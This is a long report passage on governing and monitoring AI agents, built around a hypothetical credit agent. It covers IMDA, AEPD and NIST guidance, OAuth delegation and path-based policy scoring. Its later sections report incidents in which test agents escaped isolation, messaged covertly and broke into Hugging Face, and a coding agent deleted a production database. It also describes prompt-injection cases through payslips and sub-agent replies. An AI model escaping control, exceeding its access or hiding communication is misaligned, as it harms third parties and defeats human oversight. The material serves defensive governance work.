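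**Separate storage** keeps the sensitive documents out of the trace. Step 3 would contain the hash of the payslips and a reference to a protected archive, and few employees would have access to both the trace and the archive. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access according to how detailed the records are and how many there are. A programmer looking for the payslip fault could work with traces that do not identify anyone. The employee who answers the complaint would get one full trace, and a manager would see only totals.

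**Deletion** of an entry breaks a hash chain, but the lender can delete the payslips without breaking it if they are stored separately. The host program picks a random value r and puts H(r || payslips) into the entry in place of the payslips. The lender later deletes both the payslips and r from the archive. The entry has not changed, so the chain still verifies, and without r nobody can test guesses about what the payslips contained. Because nobody can check the sub-agent's reading of the payslips once they are deleted, the lender should first wait until the applicant can no longer challenge the refusal.

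Free-text fields can retain personal data that has been deleted elsewhere. *Agentic process evidence* presents it as an advantage that the signed statement keeps its information after a company has deleted or amended the logs. But if the optional summary in that statement reads "refused because the applicant's income fell during sick leave", the lender still holds the most sensitive information from the payslip after deleting the payslip itself.

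## Government guidance for agents and control of their access, 2026

An agent trace can include the name of the responsible employee, but anyone can type a name into a log. To show that the employee authorised the agent, the lender has to control how the agent gets access to each system. In 2026 several public authorities published agent-specific guidance on this problem.

### Singapore's framework

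Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, presented it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly. The current version is 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

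The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or buy agents, so a lender in Singapore would not break the law merely by ignoring it. But IMDA stresses that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

| Dimension | Main recommendations | Possible application to the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Choose suitable uses, limit the agent's powers and give it an identity | Block every tool outside the five steps |
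| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Allocate responsibilities, set approval checkpoints and audit the approvals | Decide who approves refusals |
| Implement technical controls and processes | Test the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it and review changes | Begin with small loans |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell people what the agent may do and whom to contact, and train staff | Put a contact person in the refusal letter |

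Under the first dimension, IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it can choose how to reach its goal). An agent that plans its own research but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. A lender can reduce the risk by limiting either.

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs and, for process-driven work, having it follow a set procedure instead of inventing its own. It also recommends that the organisation be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and contain the damage, for example by running risky tasks in a closed environment.

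IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt. If the document sub-agent should never send letters, the lender should not give it access to the letter tool. If only a less reliable limit is possible, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

The recommendations on identity and authority are the most precise in the framework:

- Each agent should have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically.
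- The organisation should link that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.
- It should record the capacity in which the agent acts, such as independently or for a particular user.
- One central system should issue and track all agent identities and their permissions.
- Permissions should generally be narrow, limited to a time or session, and non-transferable.
- As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should record each delegation.

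Under the second recommendation, a lender could link the credit agent to "Consumer Lending" and follow the framework without naming anybody. The lender should also name an employee, because a department can't explain a particular decision.

### Approvals, logs and the changes in version 1.5

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to be consulted about. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, and its examples of high-stakes actions include those that may trigger liability. The credit agent's refusal letter fits both descriptions. A lender that followed this advice would have an employee approve each refusal before the letter went out, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require.

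This would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but the lender need not treat every outcome alike. In the framework, the software company Dayos describes sorting its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%. By the same test, the credit agent might approve small loans alone but only prepare refusals for human review.

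An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, since few people can judge a long log quickly. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to justify the decision in writing. IMDA also recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. An employee who approved 400 refusals in a row at 20 seconds each would stand out on both measures. A low override rate alone is weaker evidence, because the agent may have been right. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

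IMDA tells organisations to decide first what their logs are for, such as intervening in real time or finding faults, and to prioritise high-risk activities. It says they should monitor the agent's exchanges with users, its tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that they can locate a failure. Each type of alert should have a defined response, from a later review to an immediate halt. IMDA suggests tracing standards such as OpenTelemetry, but does not specify log fields or a retention period.

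A test by Google and Singaporean agencies illustrates the value of recording intermediate steps. They asked an agent that operates a web browser to fill in applications for social assistance, and checked whether it left out irrelevant personal details. It included them in a significant number of cases. In the log of its reasoning, the agent appeared to treat the details as relevant in some cases and to assume in others that it had to enter everything it had received. These two faults need different corrections, and the testers could not have told them apart from the completed forms alone.

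IMDA also wants organisations to prevent anyone from deleting the records of failed runs. A European lender could not apply this literally to payslips and bureau reports, which it would have to store separately and eventually delete.

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The four dimensions stayed the same. The main changes were:

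- Controls, logging and monitoring now count among an agent's core components.
- The risk assessment also considers how complex the system is and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent.
- A new overview compares limits built into the system with instructions in a prompt.
- The advice on approvals now covers override rates and response times.
- New recommendations deal with reviewing changes, because a small change to one agent can disrupt others that depend on it.
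- IMDA added risks specific to several agents working together, and case studies from companies and government agencies.

The case studies make the advice much easier to apply, but most are the organisations' own accounts and few report failures. In one of the most relevant to lending, OCBC's private bank uses agents to draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth, but the agents make no credit decisions and people check and approve the results.

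### Guidance from data protection authorities

In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, published a longer document, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. AEPD is separate from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. AEPD describes the document as an introduction, and it creates no new duties. It still matters more to a Spanish lender than Singapore's framework does, because AEPD enforces the GDPR and can fine companies that breach it.

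The AEPD expects an organisation that introduces an agent to document how personal data flow through it, including every outside company involved and its role under the GDPR. The organisation must also update its Article 30 register. For the credit agent, the changes might include a new recipient (the language model's developer), a transfer of data outside the EU, and different retention periods.

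AEPD recommends that logs contain a lot of detail in some places and almost none in others. To trace what happened to personal data, an organisation should record what each reasoning process handled, which sources it used, and each service's inputs and outputs. To make a decision repeatable, the organisation should also keep the settings that control randomness and be able to feed the saved values back into the system.

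However, a language model that serves several purposes can accumulate data about the same people from all of them. AEPD therefore advises a "no log" policy for such shared components, under which they should record the origin and type of each request but not its content. The organisation can keep the content in a separate log for each purpose. The lender would then store the full credit trace, and the model's developer would store no prompts. This division is sensible, but the lender has to save the prompts at the time because it cannot get them from the developer later.

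Logs also contain information about employees. AEPD notes that people may have a right to access records of the prompts they wrote, and recommends replacing users' names with codes and setting expiry dates.

AEPD's most useful test for agents is the "rule of 2", which began in browser security and which Meta, among others, has adapted. An agent should not combine all three of these features:

1. It processes input that nobody has checked.
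2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It acts automatically.

The credit agent has all three because it reads files from strangers, fetches bureau reports and sends letters without approval. AEPD says that nobody should allow such a configuration. AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, so an agent that complies with it may still breach data protection law.

The lender could remove the third feature by having an employee approve each letter, or it could keep unchecked text away from the main agent. In the second case, the document sub-agent would read the payslips and return only the income figures, in a fixed format. It could not act outside that task. The application form would also need fixed fields. A forged payslip could still produce a false income figure, but an instruction hidden in it could not reach the agent that queries the bureau. IMDA similarly recommends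 that agents exchange structured data instead of free text.

AEPD's list of moments for human approval is very close to IMDA's, and both include the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. AEPD asks more of the approver, who needs the authority to change the result, independence from pressure, the relevant information and enough time for each case. It also suggests that two people check high-impact decisions.

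The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a similar analysis before AEPD did, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. France's CNIL has since published a note on agents, which it links to its work with the G7 data protection authorities, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### NIST's unfinished work

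The United States has completed much less guidance on agents' access. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme, launched by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help industry develop standards and open protocols so that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. NIST's role includes holding technical meetings and identifying gaps in existing standards.

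The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues deals with the narrower problem of how to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. Much about auditing is still open. The paper asks how to make agents log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took or approved an action can't credibly deny it later. It also asks how to link that evidence to a person's authorisation.

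Suppose an employee digitally signs an approval that reads "send the letter for application 4477". The signature proves that someone used the employee's key, but the agent could still change the letter after the approval. To bind the employee to the letter itself, the signature should cover the exact text and recipient. If the employee instead signs a general mandate to process applications, the signature shows only that the agent had permission to do that work, not that the employee approved a particular refusal.

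Recording intent is even harder. A log can store the reason the agent gives for a bureau query, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Even a tamper-evident record could therefore contain a false explanation.

Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to issue and withdraw its keys, and how it can prove its authority for a specific action. They list several candidate standards, including these:

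| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth | Issue tokens that give the agent limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Convey who the user is and how that person logged in |
| SPIFFE | Give the running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's accounts across systems |
| NGAC (Next Generation Access Control) | Decide on access from the properties of users, data and events |

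The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a 10 November talk by one of the paper's authors. The project to demonstrate these standards in NIST's laboratory was still being planned then. It is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples from commercially available products. Two of the paper's other authors have published blog posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

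The overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, are at an even earlier stage for agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including a single agent and several agents working together. NIST began the project in 2025 and renamed it in October 2026 to match the government's new term for AI. The only downloadable outline covers predictive AI, which includes static models such as a credit scorecard. Federal agencies that use agents therefore still have to adapt the general catalogue themselves.

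One completed American document on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One of the practices is collecting and keeping evidence. The document's definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If a lender's agent followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a payslip, the lender would have a security incident but not a control incident.

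### Access control for the credit agent, step by step

OAuth is the most developed of these standards for granting access. It lets a program use a service without the user's password by giving it a token, a short piece of data specifying what its holder may do. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation.

The lender would need an authorisation server, which issues the tokens, and a gateway, through which all the agent's tool calls pass. For application 4477, the process could work as follows:

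1. **A separate identity.** The lender registers the credit agent and the document sub-agent as two programs, each with its own secret key. Neither uses an employee's login.
2. **A mandate from a person.** The head of consumer lending authorises the credit agent to process applications, within limits that the authorisation server stores.
3. **A token for one application.** When application 4477 arrives, the agent's host program proves the agent's identity with its key. The server issues a token that permits the necessary steps and expires after two minutes.
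4. **A check at each tool call.** The host program attaches the token to the bureau query. The gateway checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers this query, and writes its contents to the log.
5. **A narrower token for the sub-agent.** The host program exchanges the first token for one that permits the sub-agent only to read the payslips, for 30 seconds.
6. **Revocation.** If something goes wrong, the lender cancels the tokens and disables the agent's identity, so that it cannot obtain new ones.

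The two tokens could contain the following information. The names in brackets are standard OAuth fields.

| Content | Credit agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Person who gave the authority (`sub`) | Head of consumer lending | Head of consumer lending |
| Program acting (`act`) | Credit agent | Document sub-agent, called by the credit agent |
| Service that accepts it (`aud`) | Lender's gateway | Payslip archive |
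| Permissions (`scope`) | Read application, query bureau, send letter | Read payslips |
| Case | Application 4477 | Application 4477 |
| Valid from and until (UTC) | 10:14:01 to 10:16:01 | 10:14:09 to 10:14:39 |

The second row distinguishes delegation from impersonation. With delegation, the token names both the head of consumer lending and the agent, whereas with impersonation it would name only the head of consumer lending, and the log would look as if that person had queried the bureau. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2020 OAuth standard for exchanging tokens supports both methods, so the lender has to choose delegation deliberately.

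An investigator could read too much into the first row. The token names the employee who authorised this kind of work, because the applicant has no rights in the lender's systems to pass on, but that employee never saw application 4477. The lender should record the mandate and its limits next to the token, so that nobody mistakes a general authorisation for a decision on an individual application.

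The "case" row is just as important because an ordinary OAuth permission, a label such as "query bureau", does not specify whose report the agent may fetch. If the token also contains the application number, the gateway can refuse a query about anyone but the applicant, or a second query for the same application.

Expiry matters more than revocation for an agent this fast. The run described earlier took 21 seconds, too short for an employee to notice a problem and revoke a token, so revocation mainly prevents the next run. Many services also verify a token's signature and expiry without checking with the authorisation server whether it has been revoked, so they would accept a revoked token until it expired. Revoking the credit agent's token does not automatically revoke the sub-agent's either, because the exchange standard does not require the server to link the two.

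A stolen token can be as useful to an attacker as a stolen password while it remains valid. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. For an agent, one obvious precaution is to have the host program hold the token and never show it to the model, so the model can't reveal it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes going further than ordinary OAuth by using three linked credentials: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to the agent. A service can verify all three before it responds. The paper also suggests translating permissions that users express in ordinary language into precise, auditable rules. This is attractive for personal assistants, whose users will not write access rules themselves, but a mistranslation would give the agent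 the wrong permissions.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, reports a similar arrangement in the Singaporean framework. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues an agent a signed credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks and logs any action outside those limits. A lender could set a daily ceiling on loans in the same way.

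### What a shared service account loses

Many organisations would find it simpler to give the credit agent, its sub-agent and the nightly reporting program a shared service account. The bureau might then complain about an unexplained query.

| Question | Shared service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Which program made the query? | One of the three | The credit agent |
| Who gave it the authority? | The account does not show this | The head of consumer lending |
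| For which application? | Unknown, unless another log shows it | 4477 |
| How long would a stolen credential work? | Until someone changed it | Two minutes at most |
| What stops if the lender withdraws access? | All three programs | Only the credit agent |

Even with a shared account, a good agent trace can contain the answers to some of these questions, but it depends on the agent's own software to record correctly which program acted. With separate tokens, the gateway can verify this independently.

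Delegated tokens are useful only with systems that accept them. A credit bureau may recognise only the lender's own account, in which case the delegation chain from employee to agent ends at the lender's gateway. The gateway should then check and log the token, and pass the query to the bureau under the lender's account with a reference number that both sides record.

### Limiting an agent whose actions nobody can predict

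Fixed permissions suit the credit agent's five steps, and IMDA notes that most authorisation systems use them. But agents in more complex settings may need permissions that change with the task, context and risk.

An organisation could start a general-purpose assistant with very little access and let it ask for more. IMDA recommends such escalation paths, but warns that people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

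Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy remembers some approvals to reduce the number of requests. It can read files freely, needs approval in each session to edit them, and can keep permission to run a particular command for a whole project. But remembered approvals can cover too much. A developer might allow a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later run a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. Tencent says that CodeBuddy can require new approval when such a command looks suspicious. This protection depends on recognising suspicious commands, which is much less certain than applying a fixed permission.

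Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, limits where its coding agents can act by letting developers choose a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can run some commands without asking for approval each time. This works well when the agent's work can stay inside the sandbox until someone has reviewed it, but is little help when the agent's task is to send letters or make payments.

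Even when each permission is set correctly, an agent can expose restricted information by combining data from several sources. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of the combined data and whether the user may see the resulting answer. For example, an employee might be allowed to see a team's total pay for March and for April, and an agent that compared the totals could reveal the salary of the one person who joined in between.

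Organisations can at least test for simpler leaks. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent at the property company City Developments Limited using seven user accounts and four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts were not permitted to access, and compared the answers with those from authorised accounts. Such a test can prove that a leak exists, but it cannot rule out leaks through questions the testers did not ask.

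Dynamic permissions could solve part of the problem if a separate program granted them by fixed rules, for instance by allowing the bureau query only after the application has passed an identity check. If a language model decides which permissions another agent needs, access control itself becomes unpredictable, which seems unwise for high-risk actions.

### Delegation through several agents

A chain of agents should lose authority as it gets longer. If P(1) is the set of permissions the lender gives the credit agent, and P(2) is the set the credit agent passes to its sub-agent, the rule is

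P(2) ⊆ P(1)

and the same applies at every later step. An authorisation server can enforce this rule easily if every delegation passes through it. OAuth's exchange standard does not itself require the second token to be narrower, so the lender must configure the server to refuse a wider one.

IMDA's general recommendation is that permissions should be non-transferable. This points to an even stricter approach, in which the sub-agent would inherit no permissions and would receive new ones from the server. AEPD advises against passing privileges between agents except in flows that the organisation has authorised in advance. The credit agent's hand-over to its document sub-agent is such a flow. Neither recommendation fits well when an agent creates sub-agents as it works and those sub-agents create others. IMDA lists such repeated delegation among the cases that current systems handle badly.

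When a request passes through several agents, an OAuth token can list the earlier ones, but the token exchange standard treats that list as information only. A service deciding whether to allow the request considers only the person and the agent currently acting. An investigator can use the list to reconstruct the chain, but a bureau that wanted to refuse any request that had passed through an untrusted agent would need an additional rule.

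Narrow tokens do not stop a sub-agent from influencing the agent above it. The document sub-agent cannot query the bureau, but it could return the sentence "also fetch the report for the applicant's brother", and the credit agent, which can query the bureau, might do so. This could happen even with every token valid and each permission narrower than the last. Restricting the sub-agent's reply to a fixed format and checking whose report the credit agent requests therefore matter as much as the tokens.

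Access is also hard to control when one agent works for several people. Suppose a loan officer and a marketing employee share an assistant in a group chat. If the assistant had both people's permissions, the marketing employee could learn about customers' debts. If it had only the permissions they share, it might be unable to help either. IMDA notes that authentication systems usually assume a single individual and have trouble with such arrangements. For now, the safest solution is probably to run each request separately with the requester's permissions and keep the answers out of the shared chat.

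The hardest chains cross company boundaries. If the sub-agent runs on the software company's servers, the lender must either issue the token itself or trust the software company's authorisation server, and the two companies must agree on what each permission means. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents in bought software to their supplier's platform by default, which avoids much of this problem. Applicants may also begin to send their own agents. A lender would then want proof that the applicant had authorised the agent to share three months of payslips, but Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of NIST's project.

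## Monitoring agents in operation

An agent can misuse access it legitimately has, so organisations also need to monitor what it does. Monitoring practice developed around models that make predictions. Monitoring an agent also requires assessing the order of its actions.

### From drift to sequences of actions

The usual problem with a static model is drift. For instance, a credit scorecard built on salaried employees' records may become less accurate once many self-employed people apply. Analysts look for drift by comparing new applications with the training data, and old scores with later repayments. The second comparison is slow because borrowers can take a year or more to default. It is also incomplete because nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

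Engineers automated much of this work through MLOps, which applies older methods of continuous software testing to machine learning. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

An agent's behavior can get worse while its results stay the same. Suppose the credit agent began to query the bureau before checking that an application was complete. It would collect people's debt histories unnecessarily, but its refusal rate might not change, so the fault would be visible only in the order of the steps.

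### NIST's survey of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote NIST AI 800-4 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report documents what practitioners find difficult, and it creates no duties and prescribes no method. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The researchers also reviewed 87 papers but stopped at June 2025, so the review doesn't cover the 2026 research on agents.

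They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it checks | Possible measure for the credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of payslips the sub-agent misreads |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides steady service | Bureau queries that time out |
| Human factors | How well the system works with people | Refusal letters that applicants misunderstand |
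| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Payslips containing hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Letters that lack the required reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's wellbeing | Access to credit in poorer districts |

Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both the workshops and the papers. Workshop participants talked more about human factors, while the papers focused more on security. A lender looking for tested ways to monitor legal compliance will therefore find relatively few.

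The main gap across all six categories is a lack of trusted guidelines and standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how much a measure had to change before someone should act, and what to do when an anomaly appeared. Public databases of AI incidents are of limited use for comparisons because each uses its own criteria.

The main operational barrier is that logs are scattered across a system's parts. Messages between agents take time to arrive, so nobody can capture the state of every agent at one instant. If the logs share a run number, an investigator can join them later, but a monitor that has to stop a bad action has to work from the entries available so far.

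Participants also mentioned privacy, the cost of monitoring long agent tasks, a shortage of qualified staff and weak incentives to report incidents. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the credit agent, how often to monitor depends on the check. The lender should compare the names before every bureau query, but it might test for discrimination monthly because that test requires a large sample of decisions.

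### Rules that depend on earlier steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each action against everything the agent has already done. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product based on the idea.

They call one run of an agent a path and write it as

P = (s(1), s(2), …, s(n))

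Here P stands for a path, not a set of permissions. Each step s(i) in the path has an input, an output and a type, which is a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. P(i) is the path up to step i, and s* is the action the agent proposes next, which has no output yet. A is the agent's identity, together with registered facts such as its purpose and owner. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which have opened confidential files.

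A policy j is then a function

π_j(A, P(i), s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The number is the probability that s* would break rule j. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. In this notation, ordinary access control is a policy that depends only on A and the type of s*. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy, because it makes some actions less likely but cannot stop them.

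Suppose the credit agent is also allowed to email an applicant's employer to confirm the job. An email sent before the agent opens the bureau report can reveal little, but one sent afterwards could disclose the applicant's debts. Access control would permit the two steps in either order, because each is allowed on its own.

One of the example policies in the paper covers this case. The organisation rates the sensitivity of each data source. A message to an outsider is then scored by taking the highest rating among the sources the agent has opened so far and dividing it by the maximum possible rating. If the application form is rated 1 out of 10 and the bureau report 8, the email scores 0.1 before the agent opens the report and 0.8 afterwards. The lender would have to exempt letters to the applicant, because otherwise the rule would flag every refusal.

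A second rule might return 0.1 because nobody has verified the employer's email address. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the rules as

v(i) = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…

With scores of 0.8 and 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Their interpretation of v(i) as the probability of breaking at least one rule is correct only if violations of the rules are independent. If the same fact triggers two rules, the formula counts it twice.

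Depending on the score v(i), the checking program allows the action, pauses it or blocks it. When it pauses an action, it may ask an employee to decide. If the employee approves the action, that approval becomes part of the path and can lower later scores.

### A risk budget

An organisation may also limit the risk across all its running tasks by keeping the expected sum of their last-step scores, v_T, at or below a budget B. If a lender sets B at 0.5 and has 100 applications in progress, the expected last-step score can average at most 0.005 per application.

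| Applications | Number | Final score of each | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| With an unreadable payslip | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ending with an email to the employer | 2 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.89 |

The total is well over the budget, and two applications account for most of it. The lender pauses both, and an employee checks the text and the address of each email. If approval lowers each score to 0.05, the two applications together contribute 0.10 and the total falls to 0.35. Blocking all 100 applications would also satisfy the budget, but nobody would get a loan. A second goal of the framework is therefore to maximise the value of completed tasks.

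Counting only the last score can miss a disclosure. If the agent discloses the debts in an email to the employer at step 4 and sends the exempted refusal letter at step 5, the final score can be zero. The lender would do better to count the highest score in each run.

### What path rules cannot catch

The budget is only as reliable as the scores, which nobody has yet calibrated against real violations. Kyvvu's own product treats them as severity ratings. One of the paper's example rules could greatly overstate the number of violations, because it raises the score with every completed step until the run reaches a maximum length. With a limit of 40 steps, an ordinary credit application would score 0.1 at its fifth and last step. If nothing went wrong in 100 such applications, their scores would still add up to 10 expected violations, 20 times the budget.

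Path rules also depend on how finely the organisation divides a run into steps. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, the rules may not detect what the script does. The rules may also miss slow changes in behaviour when each step stays below the threshold. A rule about the order of steps cannot show whether the sub-agent read a payslip correctly.

The checking program has to sit between the agent and its tools, because an agent left to call the program itself can skip the call. If the program fails, it should block actions by default. The lender would then process no loans until somebody repaired the program, which is inconvenient but safer than running the agent unchecked.

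Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan around the checks. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. OpenAI's incident in July 2026 made the assumption much harder to rely on.

### How reviewers cope with alerts

Even an accurate monitor can produce too many alerts. Suppose a lender's agent handles 2,000 applications a day in five steps each, or 10,000 steps in total. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of those steps (about 100) and catches two genuine problems, an employee has 102 alerts to review, which takes 8.5 hours at five minutes each.

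Asking people to approve more actions adds to their workload, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that the agent may have broken a rule before the request arrives. They recommend involving people selectively and showing them the relevant earlier steps. They also suggest running a new rule for a while without enforcing it, so that staff can see how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

A language model can sort alerts before a person sees them, but it may classify the same alert differently between runs. It is sensible to let fixed rules block clear violations and use the model to group and rank the rest. The lender should also have someone examine a sample of the alerts the model dismissed.

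### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. During the testing, agents left the isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to complete their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

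OpenAI had several warnings before it recognised what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the tests | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
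| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service was compromised | Staff took it offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

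The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI made the connection nine days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring tools worked on 27 June, and the failure was in deciding what to do next. Participants in NIST's workshops had found that guidance on this decision was missing.

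Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort its security alerts helped flag the attack. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's replay of the attack, describes a log of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The company used AI agents to analyse the log in hours instead of days.

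Hugging Face's first attempt at that analysis failed because commercial models refused to process the attack commands in the log. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand whether its chosen model will process such material.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but the response was delayed, and by 14:43 agents had obtained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had staff met those limits on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests by about 13:03.

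OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and a monitor that catches a known attack may miss a different one. *Agentic process evidence* reports that independent reviewers found about 1,200 agents exchanging unauthorised messages, and spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Spoofed calls are one more reason to check an agent's log against an independent record.

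Few of the duties covered so far would have applied to OpenAI. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems on the market, not internal tests like this one. California's SB 53, discussed below, is a closer fit. If the intruders accessed personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face had to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it was still assessing the effect on customer data but had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

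Investigators may also demand the records later. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

### The deleted database

In April 2026, PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and the backups stored with it. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent deleted them in nine seconds while working in a test environment. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data.

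The damage was soon obvious, but no reviewer could have responded to an alert in nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards. The hosting company's record of the delete command is more reliable, but it shows only what happened.

Least privilege was the most relevant security control, since the agent's credential allowed far more than its task required. A path rule could also have blocked any deletion of production data without a recorded approval. PocketOS would have had no legal duty to use either control unless a law or contract required it.

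The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems would not normally cover a general coding agent. But if the GDPR applied to the rental customers' data, an accidental loss could count as a personal data breach. In that case, PocketOS would have had to inform the rental businesses without undue delay, and they would have had to decide whether to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

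### Outside reviews of a developer's monitoring

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a developer chooses to disclose about its monitoring. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

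METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

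METR's judgement shows how much a reviewer's conclusion can depend on access. A customer who had read only the public report would have had reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did. But this is only one group's judgement of one developer, and it does not establish that Anthropic missed a dangerous incident.

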